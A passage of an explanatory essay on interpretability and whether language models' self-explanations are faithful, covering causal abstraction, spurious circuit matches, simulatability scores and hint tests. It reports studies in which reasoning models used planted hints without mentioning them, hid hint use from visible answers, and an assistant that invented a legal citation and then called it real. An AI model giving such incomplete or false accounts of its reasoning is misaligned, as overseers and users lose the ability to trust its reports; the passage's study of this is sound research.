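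This reply is reasonable, but if every algorithm fits, the fact that one of them fits explains nothing, so the evidence has to come from new cases. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists other safeguards, such as assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables and intervening on several variables at once. It says these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

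### A carry digit in a language model

Restricting researchers to linear mappings rules out lookup tables but not every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mapping can join a direction that only records a property to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

The scanner network illustrates this if unit L records an opacity as 4 instead of 1 and the mapping picks out the diagonal between the L and M axes. A swap along the diagonal changes both units by the average of their two differences. If the base has neither feature (L = 0, M = 0) and the source has only an opacity (L = 4, M = 0), the differences are 4 and 0, so both units rise by 2. M is now above 0.5, and the network flags the image.

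The same thing happens for every pair of images in which only one shows an opacity. After the swap, the network flags the image if the source has an opacity and clears it if not. The swap itself carries the information from L to M, a connection that doesn't exist in the network, so the network only appears to respond to opacities. Swapping L and M separately would reveal the mistake, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which directions to separate.

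Sutter and colleagues found a realistic case in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta that gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Other researchers had suggested that the model might carry a 1 to the tens column when adding 27 and 64, as a person does. If it does, copying "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 into the run for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a carry, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one that controlled the answers well.

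They then removed the two dimensions of activity that the mapping used, and the model's accuracy barely changed:

| Part of the activity removed | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions used by the mapping | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

So the model hardly needed the supposed carry for addition. The researchers could also train a mapping that made a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a method of addition. The removal test is strong but not conclusive evidence, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't show whether the model carries digits somewhere else.

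An earlier dispute concerned a similar effect. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally, giving a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Wu and colleagues also defended the explanation as useful for predicting and controlling the network. That defence is fair if we only want control, but explaining how Llama adds 27 and 64 still requires finding the pathway it normally uses.

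### Several mechanisms for one network

Even if a test excluded every false match of this kind, more than one explanation might pass it. Méloux and colleagues checked this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to calculate XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tested two strategies for explaining the network.

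One approach is to find a circuit first and then interpret its units. A circuit is a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when the rest is deleted. In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps such as "and" and "or".

The researchers first chose only two of the possible algorithms for XOR, then looked for places in the network where either one fitted. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score for interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

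As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations, and so does the same algorithm in two places. But both XOR algorithms passed the strictest test available, and they describe different intermediate steps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not show where in a network each variable is.

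Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful enough. Besides giving the same outputs as the model (behavioural faithfulness), the explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation because it uses one more unit. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

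They also consider a pragmatic response, which is to accept several explanations if each helps people predict and control the network. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know why the scanner model flagged an image can ignore the differences between two internal accounts if both attribute the flag to the marker, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from using the marker has to consider those differences, because each account may imply removing different units.

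### Mechanisms in the philosophers' sense

The name "mechanistic interpretability" suggests a link with Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), and point out that such explanations show how one could change or control the outcome.

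The description fits the research well. An account of how the scanner network's early layers detect the printed marker, how M records it and how M triggers a flag would have parts, activities and an organisation. Patching tests whether each part contributes. Such an account, tested by patching, goes beyond the trace of seven million weights that Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation, because it also shows which steps make a difference.

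However, a direction can pass Craver's test for parts of a mechanism, that changing the part changes the whole and vice versa, even if the network doesn't use that direction. The diagonal direction passes because swaps along it change the flags, and giving the network an image with a marker changes both the output and the activity along the diagonal. Philosophers who worked on cells and brains could usually assume that the parts they studied, such as a membrane or a neuron, were real. Researchers can define a new "part" of a network by drawing a line through its space of activity, so they need additional evidence that the network uses it.

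Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one true way to divide a network. They discuss sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers train to break internal activity into separate features. Depending on the settings, these produce a few broad features or many narrow ones. Some researchers treat this as a failure to find the real features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and no level is the only correct one. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene.

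This argument is convincing for broad and narrow features. "The network detects a printed label" and "the network detects these four letters" can both be true, and the second adds detail to the first. But the argument doesn't settle the XOR case, where Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed, and the two algorithms are competing explanations at the same level. Either the network calculates "A or B" on the way to its answer or it doesn't, unless we give up the idea that such claims describe the network at all.

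### Whether large models have such explanations

Most of the clear results come from small networks or narrow tasks, and how far they extend is uncertain. The approach assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues cite some evidence for this, including studies in which researchers deleted much of a network with little loss of performance. But a network that still works without many of its connections may have used them before they were deleted.

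Researchers also disagree about how large models store information. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable in a large pretrained language model that needs a non-linear mapping, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If that is also true of large models, researchers will miss some of the real steps if they allow only linear mappings and find steps that aren't there if they allow any mapping.

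A large model may also follow a simple algorithm only most of the time. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it always treats as matching. We could say that it uses the simple algorithm and gets that pair wrong, or we could describe a longer algorithm that includes the exception and fits perfectly. Geiger and colleagues note that by their own definition the network implements the longer one, although the simpler one may explain more. Calling the exception an error makes sense only if the simple algorithm describes what the network is doing. That is easy to accept when there is one exception, and the simple algorithm is then an idealisation of the kind Fleisher defends. But a network with thousands of exceptions may have no explanation much shorter than the network itself.

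Checking every circuit is also impractical in large models. Méloux and colleagues could do it for networks with a few units, but not for a modest network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In the small final part of that network alone, they found 3,209 circuits that worked. They acknowledge that non-uniqueness may be less serious in large language models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

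## 2020 to 2026: prediction as the test of an explanation of a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. It may be a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, or a post hoc explanation, which is written afterwards. Nobody can yet check self-explanations against a full account of what happened inside a large model, so many researchers ask instead whether these explanations help someone predict what the model will do next.

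### How the test works

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The predictor may be a person or a second language model, often called a judge. A typical test has four steps:

1. Show the predictor an input and the model's answer to it.
2. Ask how the model will answer a new or altered input.
3. Show the predictor the explanation of the original answer, and ask again.
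4. Run the model on the new input and see which predictions were right.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, trace the idea of testing an explanation by prediction to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. They compare predictions made before and after seeing an explanation, a method they take from Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's 2020 experiments. In 2024 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested language models' explanations on altered questions, but they measured prediction accuracy only with the explanation, so any explanation looks good if the model is easy to predict without it.

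Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a score called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The score is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction right, 0 if it does not help, and negative if it makes predictions worse.

Suppose a program wrote "I flagged it because of the opacity" under each image the scanner model flagged. Someone who knew nothing about the model would guess its output correctly for 50% of the hospital's images. If she believed the explanation, she would guess correctly for 80%, a normalised gain of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The true explanation, "I flagged it because of the marker", would give a gain of 1. But a researcher who had only the false one would see a large gain and might well conclude that the explanation was faithful.

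### Self-explanations of frontier models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people described in seven public datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each of the 7,000 test pairs contained two cases that differed in at most two features. Five smaller or cheaper models acted as predictors.

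Every model's explanations raised average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, the gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall from perfect prediction. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations.

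Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve.

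Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If an explanation helps only because it makes sense of the answer, the replacement should help just as much. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

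The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. So most of the predictive information was available to a model given only the question and the answer. It could have come from general knowledge, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease.

### Human predictors and model judges

Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They altered the questions in ways that occur in ordinary conversation:

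- **A different word:** "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- **A different quantity:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- **Added context:** "Is this animal a good pet?" now mentions that the animal is a large wild tiger.
- **A changed assumption:** A question about the king of France becomes one about what would happen if France had a president instead.

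They also had language models write altered questions. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3.

Post hoc explanations raised a weaker model judge's score by an average of 31.5 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15.6, and chains of thought gave almost the same results. Part of this gain may reflect willingness to guess, because the judges first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer the answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

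The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved their prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest. The result seems more worrying than that, because people whose confidence rises much faster than their accuracy may check the model's answers less often. Participants' written reasons include cases where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct guess.

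The model judge's predictions matched the participants' on only about 60% of the questions that both answered, which suggests that model judges are a poor substitute for people. The study is too small to show how much explanations help people in general.

### Attributions compared with self-written reasons

Attribution methods can also explain a language model's answer, by scoring the words or sentences of the text it was given. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such attributions with self-explanations. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the change in the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

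| Explanation given to the judge | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The sentence with the highest score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| High-scoring evidence rewritten by a language model to read more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's post hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent versions were much less useful than a plain statement of which sentence mattered. Chains of thought were by far the most useful. They had no clear advantage in Hong and Roth's other study, though, so the ranking seems to depend on the task.

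A chain of thought can also help because it contains information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for the latter. Any careful reader could have supplied that information. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

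### How judges can bypass an explanation

A judge may predict a model's answer by doing the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested for this in text classification, such as identifying a person's occupation from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A judge that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

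Judges that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets, which required predicting at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts were probably hard for both the judges and the classifier. Three of the four judges improved only slightly when explanations were added. The explanations may have contained little useful information, so the small gains don't prove that the judges ignored them.

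One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another way to score well without giving any information about how the classifier works. They tried an "explanation" that only named the class, in effect revealing that Class_0 means surgeon, and it scored higher than every real method of the same type that they tested.

They recommend including more of the model's mistakes in the test and comparing each method with an explanation that only leaks the labels. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of the problem by subtracting the accuracy the judge reaches without an explanation. Their comparison with other models' explanations also helps, because it shows how much of a gain comes from general information about the task.

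### Hints that change the answer

Other researchers test whether a model's explanation includes a known cause of its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should include the hint as a cause.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and, according to Eftekharizadeh, found that chains of thought could systematically omit a cue that had clearly influenced the answer. A 2025 Anthropic study extended the method to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In most cases where these models used a hint, they did not mention it.

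Later results depend on which text counts as the explanation. Many reasoning models produce "thinking" text that users may not see, followed by a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
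| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers. Someone who read only its answers would have a much less complete explanation.

These figures may overstate how often models acknowledge a hint's influence. Researchers often count mentions by searching for keywords, and the list in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) includes "notice" and "note that", which a model could write for many other reasons. A model can also mention a hint without saying it affected the answer.

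Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow a misleading hint. Hints are also an unusual kind of cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for improving explanations that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on more general questions.

### Causes that nobody planted

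Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, much of it in responses to real users' prompts. An AI agent proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. For example, the model Gemma 3 gave the range of a short piece of random-number code as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. The code's two settings were called "max" and "min", although the "max" setting, 10, was not the highest possible result. The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the settings "a" and "b".

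The researchers then asked a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. In some cases, the judge could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved the judge's predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested.

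The tools usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The judge therefore had to infer causes from what appeared together. The result does not apply to methods such as patching, because the judge could read the internal activity but not change it.

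Training models on the results of the experiments was more successful. The models got better at predicting how edits would change their own answers, including in hint tests that were not part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. So a model can learn to predict the effect of a suggested change without becoming reliably better at saying which change matters.

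### What would count against a claim about self-explanation

In September 2026 Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for a more specific claim, that the process which writes an explanation draws on whatever caused the answer. As a cue, he used the false expert opinion mentioned in the discussion of patching. Three small models chose a wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the cue named it. In three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the cue, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

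If the explanation omits the cue, the cue might have had no influence on how the model wrote it, or might have influenced it without being mentioned. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking inside the model, and Eftekharizadeh argues that each piece of internal evidence needs a control with the cue's identity removed.

For example, he copied activity from the run that produced an answer into the run that explained it, and the explanation's next-word probabilities moved by 0.194 on his scale. They moved by almost as much, 0.189, when he copied activity from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option. Almost any copied activity would apparently have had this effect, so the first result is not good evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

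He required that editing a control pattern in the network's activity reproduce less than half of the effect of editing the cue pattern, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The three main models failed this test. A fourth passed on one measure, but its cue-pattern edits were about 3 to 12 times as large as its control edits, which might explain the difference.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh says that failing these tests shows only that the evidence has not established that a model's explanation draws on the cause of its answer, since the information could take a path nobody tested. That caution is reasonable, but it means an argument for self-knowledge can fail this standard even if the model has self-knowledge.

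### When altered inputs reveal the cause

Hint tests and simulatability tests both show whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers. If an explanation omits a hint that changed the answer, a predictor who trusts it will wrongly expect the answer to stay the same when the hint is removed. The prediction fails because removing the hint removes the actual cause of the answer.

The same is true of the scanner model. Suppose the explanation for its output on the X-ray of the woman in intensive care, which has both features, is "because of the opacity". A researcher could test this explanation with three edited versions of the X-ray.

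| Change to the image | Model's output | Prediction from "because of the opacity" | Prediction from "because of the marker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both features | Clear | Clear (right) | Clear (right) |
| Remove only the opacity | Flag | Clear (wrong) | Flag (right) |
| Remove only the marker | Clear | Flag (wrong) | Clear (right) |

Altering the input exposes the false explanation only if one of the two features changes without the other. Mayne and colleagues take their altered cases from real data, because invented ones can be medically impossible. But features that are correlated in the data are also correlated in these cases. If a researcher paired each scanner image with another at random from the hospital's files, the false explanation would still give the right prediction 80% of the time. Allowing only two differences between cases helps, but those two differences can be in the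 correlated features.

Poché and colleagues' advice to include more of the model's mistakes in the test would work well here. The scanner model is wrong about the lungs on exactly the images with one feature but not the other. If these made up half of the test, the false explanation would be right 50% of the time and its gain would fall to zero.

Mayne and colleagues point out that changing one feature at a time can also miss the way features combine. Suppose a model flags any image with an opacity or a marker, and the woman's image has both. Removing just one would leave the flag in place, so a researcher might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would clear the image.

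A researcher also has to think of the right feature. Images from portable scanners might be slightly blurrier than others, and a network could respond to the blur instead of the marker. To find out which, a researcher would have to erase the marker and leave the blur, because portable scans differ from ordinary ones in both. Tests of this kind cannot distinguish two explanations that imply the same output for every possible input but describe different internal steps.

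### Whether predictive gain is all that users need

Most users want to know whether to accept an answer and what the model is likely to do in similar cases. If an explanation improves their predictions, whether it describes the model's calculations seems irrelevant. Zerilli's point that we can explain people without describing their neurons applies here too. A causal explanation also has to be tested by its predictions, so a critic who rejects an explanation that predicts well seems to be asking for something no user could notice.

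Sarkar (2024) supports part of this argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He thinks users need explanations that help them make decisions. Someone who asks a model to write a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of how the network produced it might only confuse them.

But Sarkar does not think self-explanations should count as explanations of the model. He calls them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe, and wants systems to label them with a warning. He mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT had invented the case but replied that it was real. The lawyer needed an independent check, which ChatGPT could not provide because it was also the source of the citation.

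Sarkar's argument that self-explanations cannot reflect the real process is too strong. He says that writing an explanation is just another run of the model, without access to the earlier run. But the later run uses the same weights and usually reads the same question again, so it may recompute some of what led to the answer. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations is consistent with this. Their result and Eftekharizadeh's do not settle the question.

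A better reply to the case for predictive gain is that an average gain depends on the cases in the test. Suppose the scanner hospital starts using its new portable scanners for everyone. These scanners print no marker, so the model clears every image. The explanation that the model flags opacities had a normalised gain of 0.6 before the change, but a doctor who believes it will now be right only half the time, and all her mistakes will concern patients who have an opacity. She will take a cleared image as a sign that the patient has no opacity, when it is no evidence either way.

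Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities. An explanation can be clear, persuasive and helpful for a particular task but still hide how a model fails. Mayne and colleagues likewise warn that their score is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

A defender of predictive gain could answer by adding those cases to the test, including new scanners, edited images and removed hints. This is a good answer, but it concedes that causes matter, because an explanation that predicts what happens under all these interventions has to identify what the output depends on. The barometer example counts against Hempel's symmetry thesis for the same reason.

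A gain measured on similar questions is enough for a user who only wants to forecast a model's answers to familiar questions, but not for someone who will act on the explanation by changing an application, replacing a scanner or deciding that a model is free of bias. The source of a self-explanation also matters, because one based mostly on general knowledge of what counts as a sensible reason will tend to be right when the model behaves sensibly and wrong when the model relies on something odd, such as a printed marker.
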